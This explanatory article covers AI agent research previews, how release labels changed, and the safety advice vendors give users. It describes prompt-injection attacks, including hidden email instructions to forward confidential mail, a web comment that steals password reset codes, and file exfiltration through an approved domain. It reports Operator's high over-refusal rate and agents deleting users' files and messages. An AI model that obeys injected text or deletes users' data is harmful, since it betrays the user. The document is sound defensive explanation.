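# Research previews of AI agents and the security warnings given to their users

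## What agents can do and what the warnings are about

An AI agent is an assistant that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. With the right tools, it can open a browser, read a folder of files, run code, fill in a form or send an email, whereas a chatbot answers questions with text. The language model at the agent's center picks which action to take next. In October 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, let developers try an agent that operates a computer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with a browser agent in January 2025. By September 2026, Meta was offering a personal agent to the general public in the US, mostly for free.

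Vendors have often released these products early, usually under the label "research preview". A research preview lets the vendor learn from use, and it usually goes to a limited group with its risks stated. "Beta" is a looser word for much the same thing. "General availability" means that the vendor offers a feature as a normal, supported product. Research previews come with advice on safe use, most of which warns that the agent may make mistakes with the user's files or accounts, or that an outsider may hijack it.

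### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who want Claude to operate a desktop, describes the process in four steps. The developer's program sends Claude the user's request and a list of available tools. Claude replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "click at this point" or "take a screenshot". The program carries out the call and returns the result. Claude examines the result and either makes another call or, when the task is finished, writes an answer. Anthropic calls the repetition of the last two steps without user input the "agent loop".

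In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Claude clicks where it sees the browser and asks for a screenshot to find out what happened. It bases each round of actions on the results of the previous one. On a later turn it clicks again, types "pictures of cats" and takes another screenshot.

The model acts only through ordinary software that receives each request, performs it and reports back, so a vendor can add a check before the software acts. Anthropic's sample program also stops after ten rounds by default, to prevent an endless and expensive loop. Claude can bundle several actions into one reply, and a single bundle can complete a multistep operation. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to ask before each action in the bundle.

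Each result also goes into the same record as the user's request. By its fifth action, the model is working from one long sequence that contains what the user typed, what the agent did, and whatever was in the web pages or emails it read. Most of the problems outsiders cause start when their text enters this record.

### Read tools and write tools

*Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic's help page for its agent for files and office work, sorts an agent's tools into two groups. Read tools let the agent see content, such as an inbox or a screenshot. Write tools let it change something or send something out, such as by creating a calendar invitation, deleting a file, running a command or clicking on the screen. According to Anthropic, the damage when something goes wrong depends almost entirely on what Claude can see and what it is allowed to do.

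Several products separate reading from acting by default. In 2025, Anthropic allowed Claude Code, its programming agent, to read files outside the project folder but to write only inside it. OpenAI's Dots, which are agents that keep working between conversations, do their unprompted background research with read-only tools, so they cannot send messages, change content in apps or control the user's browser during that work, as Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reported. Meta lets users decide whether its agent only reads their mail or can also send it, according to its *Introducing Muse* (2026).

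The groups overlap, because a tool that most people would class as a reading tool may also send information. To read a web page, an agent has to send a request to the server that holds it, and that request can carry data. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool able to fetch an address, load an image or show the user a link can pass stolen data to an attacker. Anthropic reduces this risk in Cowork by limiting its page-fetching tool to search results and addresses that the user has shared.

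Cowork runs its tasks in a sandbox, a temporary, isolated environment on Anthropic's servers that cannot reach the user's home or company network. Anthropic states that this isolation limits where code runs, not what Claude reads or does through the apps a user has connected.

### Mistakes and attacks

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* separates two sources of harm. Agents act with less human oversight than chatbots do, so they have more chances to misread what a user wanted. People also try to trick them.

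Agents can misread instructions even when no attacker is involved. A user might ask an agent to tidy a folder, meaning that it should sort the contents, and the agent might delete whatever looks like a duplicate. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, an overview for its staff and students, notes documented cases in which Cowork deleted files that users wanted to keep. The earliest agents were also unreliable. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, when it worked from screenshots alone, and 22.0% when it could take more steps. Agents are much better now, but in its 2026 documentation Anthropic still cautions that Claude sometimes assumes an action has worked without checking.

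The attack is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes it as social engineering aimed at an AI, in which someone other than the user or the model plants misleading instructions in material the model will read. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes a visitor's input as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user persuades a model to say something it should not. He argues that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as a matter of embarrassing output.

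Willison explains that prompt injection works because language models, which are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, cannot reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves based on its source. The user's request and the text of a web page go into the same running record, a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The model may therefore treat a sentence on the page that reads like an order as a real one. Anthropic concedes in its documentation that Claude will, in some circumstances, follow commands in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

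Willison lists more than a dozen products in which this problem turned up, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. These cases were mostly reported by researchers, and OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen significant use of prompt injection by attackers, though it expected them to work hard at it. Anthropic nonetheless ranks prompt injection as the biggest risk for AI tools that use a browser.

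Mistakes by an agent and attacks by outsiders call for different precautions. Backups and clear instructions help a good deal against mistakes, but an attacker can read the same advice and try again with new wording. Mistakes can also happen without any outside content. An agent that sees only its owner's spreadsheets can still overwrite the wrong one.

### What an injection needs

According to Anthropic, a prompt injection can succeed only if Claude can do two things at the same time: read information from outside the user's trust boundary, meaning the sources the user considers safe and under their control, and take actions that could harm the user. Anthropic also says that removing either ability makes attacks more difficult, which is a weaker claim than saying both are required, and probably a more accurate one.

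The weak point in this rule is the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources. Anthropic gives personal files and company communications as examples of trusted sources, but anyone can send text to a user's inbox, and a folder of personal files usually contains things that other people wrote. Anthropic's own example of an attack is a hostile message among a user's legitimate emails. A user who trusts text because it is in their own inbox or files, without considering who could have written it, will draw the boundary in the wrong place.

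Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can make an agent with all three fetch private data and hand it over. Untrusted content is also Anthropic's first condition, and communicating externally is one kind of harmful action. Willison adds access to private data, which the agent must have for an attacker to steal the data through it.

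The trifecta describes theft of information, while Anthropic's pair covers more kinds of attack. In Anthropic's example, the hostile email tells the agent to transfer $1,000. That attack needs no private data, so an agent without the full trifecta could still fall for it if it could make payments. The trifecta is more useful for deciding which apps to connect, though, because it names three concrete things that a user can look for. Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely. He distrusts products that promise to detect injections, since a filter that catches 95% of attacks is a failure by the standards of web security.

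### One hostile email

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email. One message looks like a supplier's inquiry but contains an instruction, invisible to the user, to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. Anthropic uses almost the same example to explain the risk. If the user has let the agent send mail, the case meets both of Anthropic's conditions and all three of Willison's.

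The best chance to prevent harm comes before the agent starts working. If the agent's connection to the mailbox is read-only, it cannot forward any messages. The wording of the request matters too. OpenAI warns that a broad instruction, such as one to review all email and take whatever action seems necessary, makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. A request for a summary is narrow and clearly does not include forwarding mail.

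On the first pass through the loop, the agent calls a tool that reads the inbox, and all twenty messages enter the running record. At this point, Anthropic scans untrusted content with classifiers, which are smaller automated detectors. If a classifier flags an instruction in Anthropic's computer use tool, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user.

If the scan misses the hidden text, the next defense is the model's own judgment. Vendors train models to resist these attacks. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply. If the model treats the hidden text as part of the email rather than as an instruction, it writes the summary and the attack fails.

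A model tricked this way requests a search for "confidential", which looks like more reading, and then asks to forward the results. The software between the model and the mailbox can still block the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) said that its agent should ask for approval before sending an email, and Meta promises the same for Muse. Here the approval request would look odd because the user hadn't asked to send any email, and an attentive user would decline it. If the user had also asked the agent to answer messages, a request to send one would look normal.

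Some products check an agent's actions automatically. Cowork has a mode in which Claude reviews each action before it runs, and Meta runs a separate "Sentinel" agent that must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, instead limits outbound requests that could be used to steal data. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, liked this design because it relies on fixed rules rather than an AI that an attacker could fool. He also inferred that ChatGPT without the setting lacks robust protection against a determined attacker trying to steal data.

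Once the mail has been forwarded, the user can do little except notice that it happened. Muse keeps a complete record of its actions, which would show the forwarding to anyone who looked, but the summary itself might be flawless. The sandbox does not prevent this harm, because the mail is sent from the mailbox that the user connected.

A subtler email could do harm without the agent taking any write action. It might contain an instruction to describe the supplier as reliable or to leave a complaint out of the summary. OpenAI describes a similar case in which a planted instruction makes an agent recommend the wrong apartment. Permission prompts and limits on outbound data do not help here, because the only output is the answer the user asked for. OpenAI acknowledges in its notes on Lockdown Mode that an injection could still affect the accuracy of a response.

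### The releases and their labels

Companies have released agents with similar capabilities under different labels. Anthropic called computer use a public beta and "still experimental". OpenAI released Operator as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited research preview, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model*. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (Willison, 2025) covered the launch the same day. OpenAI then folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, and the release note, *ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025), has no preview or beta label.

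Anthropic moved more slowly with Claude for Chrome, an agent inside the user's own browser. PPC Land's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome extension research preview with 1,000 users* (2025) reported that the first 1,000 users were all on the Max plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome release notes* record an expansion to 10,000 three weeks later. The extension then became a beta for all Max subscribers and was still in beta in 2026. Cowork also began with Max subscribers, on Macs, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). It is now available on all paid plans, with some parts still in beta.

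OpenAI also added an agent mode to Atlas, its web browser, which was in use by the autumn of 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* later reported that the company planned to retire Atlas on August 9, 2026.

The always-on agents of September 2026 reached ordinary subscribers without a preview label. Muse came first, as reported in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* call Dots a "beta" only for Enterprise customers. Agents without the label still carry risk. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes Muse Spark, the model that powers Muse, as susceptible to prompt injection when it acts as an agent, like many of its peers.

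| Launch date | Release | Label at launch | First users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Public beta | Developers | Anthropic |
| January 23, 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Research preview | Pro subscribers in the US | OpenAI |
| February 24, 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Limited research preview | Developers | The Decoder; Willison |
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | None in the release note | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | OpenAI |
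| August 26, 2025 | Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | Research preview | 1,000 Max subscribers | PPC Land |
| January 12, 2026 | Cowork (Anthropic) | Research preview | Max subscribers on macOS | Security Boulevard; Willison |
| September 8, 2026 | Muse (Meta) | None in the announcement | General public in the US | Meta; Axios |
| September 29, 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | None for Pro and Business Premium; beta for Enterprise | Eligible adult subscribers in selected markets | OpenAI |

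## What the "research preview" label does

When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it wrote that a research preview "has limitations and will evolve based on user feedback". This description lowers users' expectations and shows that the vendor wants to learn from them. At the time, the label also meant that only a small group could use the product and that OpenAI made no firm promises about it. Vendors have since kept the label but loosened the limits on who can use the products.

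### Operator's limited release

OpenAI first offered Operator only to US subscribers to ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro plan. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how outside testers in twenty countries tried to get around the agent's safeguards before the launch. Because the agent had live access to the internet, OpenAI advised the testers to avoid tasks that could do real harm, and some built mock websites and emails instead. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests might miss the worst risks, so it started with a limited group "to allow close monitoring of real-world usage".

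OpenAI's tests were small. It ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and counted 13 errors. Eight were easy to undo. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. To test for prompt injection, it used 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The final model was still susceptible in 23% of them, about seven, compared with 62% before OpenAI added defenses. OpenAI's reviewers found only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitoring program caught it.

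OpenAI also narrowed what the agent would do. It tuned Operator to be "especially cautious" for the first release, and the agent wrongly refused 45% of requests in a standard test for overcaution, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. Operator also declined banking transactions, which OpenAI tied to "this early stage".

In March 2025, OpenAI gave access to the model only to selected developers in its higher usage tiers. It named the model "computer-use-preview", so the label appeared in the developers' own code. OpenAI said it chose the name because of the risks. The model completed only 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, and a successful prompt injection could do more damage on a whole computer than inside a browser.

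OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident in Operator's "safety and usability at scale", but it gave no numerical threshold for doing so. In July 2025, just under six months after the launch, it moved the agent into ChatGPT, where Plus and Team subscribers could use it too.

### What real use can reveal

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* argues for starting with a pilot on the grounds that internal testing cannot reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the ways hostile content appears. Anthropic planned to use what it learned to improve its prompt injection detectors, train later models and design finer permission controls.

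The argument is easy to accept for mistakes. If an agent does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks, the size OpenAI used, has about a 1% chance of showing the problem. A thousand users who each give the agent ten tasks a week would together run into it about once a week, and a vendor that watches closely could find the cause before a million people have the product.

The argument is weaker for attacks. An attacker has little reason to write hidden instructions for an agent that 1,000 people use, so a pilot with few attacks is weak evidence of what will happen after a wide release. OpenAI observed in late 2025 that attackers had not yet made much use of prompt injection, but this could reflect either good defenses or a lack of worthwhile targets.

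Preview users also differ from later users. Anthropic looked for trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or sensitive. These testers probably notice odd behavior more often than the average subscriber, and missing it does them less harm.

### Preview, beta, experimental, generally available

Vendors choose their own labels, and one company may use the same label for very different things. Anthropic applies "research preview" to agents that can delete files, but its *Claude Platform release notes* also apply it to fast mode, which makes a model respond faster at a higher price. For fast mode, the label concerned access rather than danger. When fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 left research preview in October 2026, customers no longer had to request access or add a special marker to their requests.

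The "beta" label covers an even wider range of features. On November 5, 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* announced a beta that lets US subscribers link their bank, credit card and loan accounts to Claude. The next day's entry announced one that lets companies tag projects with billing codes. Users can't tell from the label alone whether a feature involves their bank accounts.

For developers, "beta" has a more exact meaning. Early versions of computer use required a named beta marker in every request, so it was hard for a programmer to turn the feature on without noticing its status. Anthropic's original documentation, *Computer use (beta)*, also warned that the tool definitions might change. On August 19, 2026, almost 22 months after the first release, Anthropic released a version that needs no marker.

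The announcement of that step, Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, is mostly about speed. Claude could now take several actions per turn, and one customer's longest insurance workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13. Under a contract with Anthropic, customers could also use the tool for work covered by HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. The announcement contains no results from attack tests. In this case general availability meant a more stable interface and firmer commercial commitments.

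A tool's label can differ by platform. Computer use is generally available from Anthropic directly and through Google Cloud, but Anthropic still lists it as a beta on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms, which offer only the earlier versions.

"Experimental" has usually applied to something smaller than a product. In the Chrome pilot, Anthropic used it for "autonomous mode", a setting in which the agent asked for approval less often. Anthropic also used it in its release notes for a set of tools that helped developers write prompts and that the company scheduled to retire in August 2026.

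### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic published detailed test results when it opened the Chrome pilot to 1,000 people in August 2025. In 123 tests covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks on Claude in autonomous mode succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one test without the new safeguards, Claude read an email posing as a notice from an employer and deleted the user's messages without asking. Anthropic wrote that it had vulnerabilities to fix before general availability and that it wanted to get these rates "much closer to zero" before it widened access.

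Anthropic widened access from 1,000 to 10,000 people three weeks later. Its *Claude for Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list new features for that date, including longer workflows that continue when the user switches tabs. They give no new attack figures. A trial with 10,000 users is still limited, but Anthropic had set a condition in August and did not report in September whether it had met it.

On November 24, 2025, Anthropic changed the label to "beta" and opened the extension to all Max subscribers. It cited results from a harder test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards and 1.4% of the time against the new Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Most of the gain came from the safeguards, which lowered the rate for Sonnet 4 to 2.0%,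 while Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards had a rate of 7.6%. Anthropic said that a rate of 1% was still a "meaningful risk".

The lowest figure did not apply to everyone, because users could choose their model. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had made the extension's default in October, had an attack success rate of 2.4%. The November update also let the agent run scheduled tasks and carry out a whole plan without further requests once the user approved it, so users were watching less of what the agent did even though each attack had become less likely to work.

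In December, Anthropic extended the beta to every paid plan and let company administrators control which sites Claude could visit. The release note contains no new measurements. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced general availability for all paid plans in 2026, along with a setting in which a safety classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. Anthropic has not been consistent about the extension's status, since a 2026 version of its safety guide still describes Claude in Chrome as a beta in the browser itself. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* acknowledges that the company's safeguards reduce the risk of injection but "cannot eliminate it".

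### Cowork

Cowork went through the same stages much faster. Anthropic launched it on January 12, 2026, for Max subscribers with Macs. In *Cowork*, Anthropic says it released the product early to find out which tasks people would give it and what they would want improved. That was the preview's main purpose, whereas the Chrome pilot had been mainly a security trial. Anthropic expected to make Cowork safer during the preview.

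Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) reported that the security firm PromptArmor had demonstrated a way around Cowork's limits on outgoing traffic that would let an attacker collect a user's files. Anthropic opened the research preview to Pro subscribers two days later and to Team and Enterprise customers on January 23, so within eleven days of the launch it was open to every paying customer with a Mac. Anthropic announced each of these expansions in a single sentence, with no evidence about safety. Windows users got access on February 10.

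Claude Cowork became generally available on April 9, 87 days after its launch. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* supports the move with signs of demand, such as the vast majority of use coming from outside engineering teams. It also announces controls that let administrators set spending limits, allow an agent to read from a connected app but not write to it, and collect logs showing whether each action was approved manually or automatically. These controls would help a company contain an accident or an attack, but they do nothing for individual subscribers. The announcement gives no attack success rates.

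Anthropic had some grounds for moving quickly. Cowork has the same foundations as Claude Code, which developers had been using for almost a year, so the company already knew a good deal about how the underlying agent behaved. But developers can often tell from a command what it will do, and Anthropic designed Cowork for people who can't. The experience with Claude Code is therefore a less reliable guide to how well Cowork's users would catch mistakes.

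General availability also did not cover all of Cowork. Anthropic had added computer use as a research preview two weeks earlier, and in July it began running sessions on its own servers as a beta. A person could therefore start a task in the supported product and, without leaving it, hand part of the work to a feature still in preview or beta.

### The warning after the label goes

Anthropic kept its warnings when it removed the labels. Its first documentation for computer use, in 2024, described the feature as a beta in one sentence and warned that it posed unique risks in another. By September 2025, Anthropic had merged the two sentences, and it later removed the mention of beta. Cowork's safety page changed in the same way between its February 2026 and November 2026 versions.

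| Product | Wording with the label | Current wording | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | "is a beta feature with unique risks" (September 2025) | "has unique risks" | Generally available from Anthropic since August 19, 2026, and on Google Cloud since August 20; beta on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms |
| Cowork | "is a research preview with unique risks" (February 2026) | "has unique risks" (November 2026) | Generally available on desktop since April 9, 2026; some versions for business customers still in beta |

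The new wording is more accurate. "A research preview with unique risks" suggests that the risks come from the product being unfinished and will go away when it is finished. The cause given in the rest of the Cowork sentence was always the agent's "agentic nature and internet access", and Anthropic hasn't changed that part. The statement that the chance of an attack is "still non-zero" is also unchanged. But the label gave people a reason to hesitate even if they never read a help page, and only those who open the page will see the remaining warning.

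Cowork's safety page also grew, from five numbered pieces of advice in February to ten by November. The additions cover topics such as scheduled tasks, control of the user's screen and sessions that run in the cloud. Anthropic was adding warnings during the months in which it declared the product ready, mostly because the product could do more.

One safeguard for computer use also changed. In 2025, when a classifier flagged a possible prompt injection in a screenshot, it steered Claude to ask the user for confirmation before the next action. Anthropic now says in its documentation that the classifier steers Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user. This may still involve asking the user, but Anthropic no longer promises that it will.

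### Shorter previews for more people

Anthropic's agents have reached Claude's Pro plan, which costs $20 a month, more quickly over time. Claude for Chrome took 114 days, and Cowork took four. On October 21, 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent, to Pro and Max subscribers on the same day.

Meta and OpenAI released their always-on agents to most users without the label. Meta released Muse directly to the general public in the US. Three weeks later, OpenAI described Dots as a beta only to its Enterprise customers.

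In September 2026, Anthropic made Claude Design and two related tools available on every plan, including the free one, but called them a beta on Enterprise plans. It seems odd that the cautious label again went to the customers most likely to have a security department. Large companies ask about support, auditing and legal compliance before they adopt a tool, and Anthropic probably uses "beta" to tell their administrators that some of this is missing. People on personal plans see no label, though a hidden instruction in an email is just as dangerous to them.

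Research previews run as small, closely watched trials are disappearing from consumer agents, though Anthropic at least still uses the name. This evidence comes from only a handful of releases by three companies, and later products could build on lessons from earlier ones. Some developer tools also kept their preview labels for a long time, as computer use did. Still, the agents that reached the public with the least delay were those designed to keep working while their owners do something else. Those would be the natural candidates for a slow release if a vendor wanted to see how an agent behaves before most people have it.

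### Who does the testing

Anthropic and OpenAI both defend previews by arguing that safeguards improve through real use. The published record supports part of this. Attack rates for Claude for Chrome fell sharply during its preview, but Anthropic credited the improvement to training on simulated web pages, better classifiers and attacks by human experts, and did not say how much the pilot's users had contributed. The clearest example of quick improvement in the OpenAI system card also came from experts. After one session with testers, OpenAI raised the share of injection attempts its monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day.

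One objection to research previews is that the public ends up doing the testing and does it badly. Willison comes closest to making this objection. When Cowork launched, Anthropic advised users on its help page to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, and Willison replied that it was not fair to ask this of people who don't program. But he thought the warnings were honest and the product was smart, and he pointed out that no vendor can guarantee that its filters will stop every future attack. In August 2025, he had also credited Anthropic for devoting most of its Chrome extension announcement to the security risks, although he doubted that anyone could build such an extension safely.

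That doubt matters because a preview assumes that the vendor can make the product acceptable by learning from its use. This is plausible for mistakes, since a vendor that sees an agent misread a request can train it to do better. It is less plausible for attacks, because attackers adapt to the vendor's changes. Anthropic itself describes prompt injection as a "moving target". If Willison is right that no guarantee is possible, then no amount of preview use will show that an agent is ready, and a vendor that drops the label has decided how much risk its customers should accept.

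PromptArmor's report on Cowork is mostly evidence against the preview. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had disclosed the same way of stealing files in 2025, before Cowork existed, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it. Cowork's first users were therefore exposed to a flaw that Anthropic already knew about and did not need a preview to find. PromptArmor did show within two days that the flaw affected the new product, which is a reason to let outsiders in early. It is a much weaker reason to let in every subscriber, because researchers need only a few accounts to test a product, and each expansion exposes more people to its flaws.

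## The safety advice users are given

A subscriber who installs an agent while researchers are still finding its flaws relies on the vendor's written advice. In October 2024, Anthropic first advised developers trying computer use to run the agent on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), keep account logins and other sensitive data away from it, let it visit only approved sites, and have a person confirm any decision with real consequences.

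Other vendors have since written their own versions. OpenAI published tips on prompt injection in November 2025 and also kept a list of best practices for the now-retired ChatGPT agent. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) covers the agents that Windows 11 users can switch on, and Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* covers the company's personal agent. Anthropic gives Cowork's users the longest list.

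| Source | Isolation | Data and files | Sites and extensions | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, computer use, October 2024 | Dedicated virtual machine or container | No account logins or other sensitive data | Approved list of domains | A person confirms consequential decisions |
| OpenAI, tips of November 2025 | Logged-out mode if the task needs no account | Only the data and logins the task needs | Approval of certain links before the agent opens them | Watch the agent on sensitive sites; check each confirmation |
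| Microsoft, Windows 11, late 2025 | Separate agent account and workspace | Six personal folders, with a choice for each agent | Permission before an agent uses a connector | Plans that users can review and approve |
| Google, Gemini Spark | Remote browser or the user's own Chrome | No tasks or schedules the user finds sensitive | Review of the sites Gemini plans to use | Active supervision, especially with connected apps |
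| Anthropic, Cowork, November 2026 | Work runs on Anthropic's servers | Dedicated folder without financial records or passwords | Trusted sites and verified extensions | Watch for unexpected patterns; approve manually when the stakes are high |

### Isolation and the dedicated folder

Ordinary software enforces isolation when it carries out the agent's requests. If the agent runs a destructive command on a separate machine, the command can destroy only what is on that machine, whether the agent misunderstood its user or was tricked by an attacker. Someone has to set up the machine and copy files in and out, which is reasonable to ask of a programmer but not of someone who wants an agent for everyday tasks such as sorting receipts.

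Vendors now mostly isolate the agent themselves. Anthropic runs Cowork's tasks on its own servers. Meta gives Muse a dedicated virtual machine, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace for each dot. But isolation does not protect what is inside the isolated machine. A hijacked Muse would have trouble reaching the user's laptop, but its virtual machine also holds the user's data. Remote isolation also reduces privacy. When Claude opens a local file from a cloud session, Anthropic processes the file on its servers.

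Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* acknowledges that computer use has no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. The user approves each app, but if Claude clicks a link in an approved email app, the link may open in a browser the user never approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the browser window but can't stop the link from opening. Anthropic still advises developers to run computer use on a dedicated virtual machine, whereas Cowork subscribers run it on their own desktops.

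Anthropic suggests creating a working folder for Claude instead of granting broad access to files. This limits careless deletions as well as theft, because Claude's file tools work only in folders that the user has connected. The user has to work out beforehand which files Claude will need, since the file tools can't reach any that are left out. The limit doesn't apply to computer use, through which Claude can open, change or delete files elsewhere on the machine.

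Microsoft set a much wider limit. In November 2025, once an administrator turned on the agent features, agents could get read and write access to Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos, where many people keep nearly all their files. To restrict this access, Microsoft advised turning the setting off. In December, it added three options for each agent (always allow, ask every time or never allow), which apply to the six folders as a group. Once an administrator turns the setting on, it applies to everyone who uses the computer, including people who have never seen the notice.

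### Keeping sensitive data away

Withholding data is the strongest protection against theft, because an agent can't hand over what it can't read. It works even against attacks nobody has seen before. Anthropic advises Cowork users to withhold financial documents, credentials and personal records. Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* is stricter, and strongly advises against using the browser agent to manage investments, handle contracts, process medical information or open work accounts with sensitive company data. It also recommends a separate browser profile without access to the user's bank, health or government accounts.

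Users don't always know where their sensitive data is, though. In an example that OpenAI gave for ChatGPT agent, a user asks for a restaurant that suits a group dinner, and the agent checks the user's calendar and recent emails. It reads a malicious comment on a web page, which directs it to fetch a password reset code from the inbox and send the code to another site. Even an inbox with no bank statements is sensitive, because anyone who can read its reset codes may be able to get into the user's other accounts. OpenAI told users to disable apps they didn't need and to clear the agent's browser data after sensitive sessions, since the browser stayed logged in to sites between sessions.

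An agent that works from screenshots captures whatever is visible on the screen, so Anthropic advises users to close sensitive files before turning on computer use. ChatGPT agent partly addressed this problem for passwords by pausing at login pages and letting the user take over the browser. OpenAI took no screenshots until the user handed control back.

In Atlas, OpenAI's browser, users could also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent had no access to their accounts. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called it "very smart" and already a tried and tested pattern. The mode hardly limits research tasks, but it can't be used for tasks inside an account.

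The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit that advises journalists on digital security, tells them to avoid agents on any device or network that stores or shares highly sensitive information. A reporter with confidential sources has good reason to keep a second laptop for running agents, though most people would find that excessive.

### Trusted sites and verified extensions

Limiting which sites an agent visits helps mainly against attacks, because it keeps the agent from reading hostile text. It also makes the agent much less useful for research, since people often want it to read pages they haven't found themselves. Even trustworthy sites can contain malicious text posted by strangers. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help planning a vacation, and the malicious instructions are in a comment on a listing or in a review. Anthropic tells Chrome users to avoid sites with user-generated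 content from unknown sources. Users who followed this advice literally could do little shopping or travel planning with the agent.

Technical limits on network access have gaps. Cowork's limits do not apply to its web search and page-fetching tools, to Claude in Chrome or to other extensions. Attackers can also send data out through an approved domain. Willison (2026) explained in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the attack PromptArmor demonstrated in January sent the stolen files through a domain on Cowork's default list of approved domains, so a user who kept the default network settings could still have lost the files.

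Extensions add tools to the agent, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. They can do harm before the agent reads any web pages. Notion, whose workplace software includes its own agents, points out that the names and descriptions of an extension's tools go into the chat context, so a malicious server could hide instructions there. It advises users to assume that any connection can influence the agent. Anthropic also warns that an extension installed on the user's computer runs with the same permissions as any other program, outside Cowork's isolated environment.

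Anthropic recommends using only verified extensions from its own directory. This gives users fewer choices but makes them less likely to install something malicious. It doesn't protect them from hostile content that arrives through a legitimate extension, since a verified mail connector will deliver an attacker's email along with all the others. Users can also install more than they realize, because one plugin may bundle several connectors and sub-agents (helper agents that take on parts of a task).

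### Watching the agent

Google calls the user's active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk" with Spark. Supervision can catch mistakes as well as attacks, but much depends on its timing. A user who has to approve an email can stop it before it is sent. Someone who is only watching may see the email go out, and stopping the task then prevents only further actions.

OpenAI compared watching an agent on a banking site to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. It built a "Watch Mode" into Atlas, meant to pause the agent when the user left a tab with a sensitive site in it. When Willison tried to trigger it in October 2025 on an online bank and GitHub, a code-sharing site, Atlas kept working after he switched to another application. He was one person testing two sites just after launch, so his results don't show how Watch Mode behaved later, but a user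 who hadn't tested it would probably have assumed it was on.

Watching an agent takes up the time it was supposed to save, and users cannot watch scheduled tasks that run while they are asleep. Google warns that users who are offline may not be able to stop an unintended action. Anthropic recommends beginning with low-risk schedules, such as summaries, and reviewing the output after each run. This review catches mistakes only after they have happened, but it can help prevent them from recurring when a task repeats.

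In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist who founded the AI security company Gray Swan AI, also suggested that users ask the agent to explain in plain language how it did a job. This is a good way to find misunderstandings but a poor way to detect a prompt injection, because the explanation comes from the same model that the attack manipulated.

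### Backups and reports

Backups let users recover deleted or overwritten files, though they don't make accidents less likely. They cost little, and a user doesn't need to understand the agent to keep them. Summer Yue, a Meta employee, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email, according to Axios. A recent backup would have undone most of the damage. But backups can't recall an email, reverse a payment or make stolen data private again.

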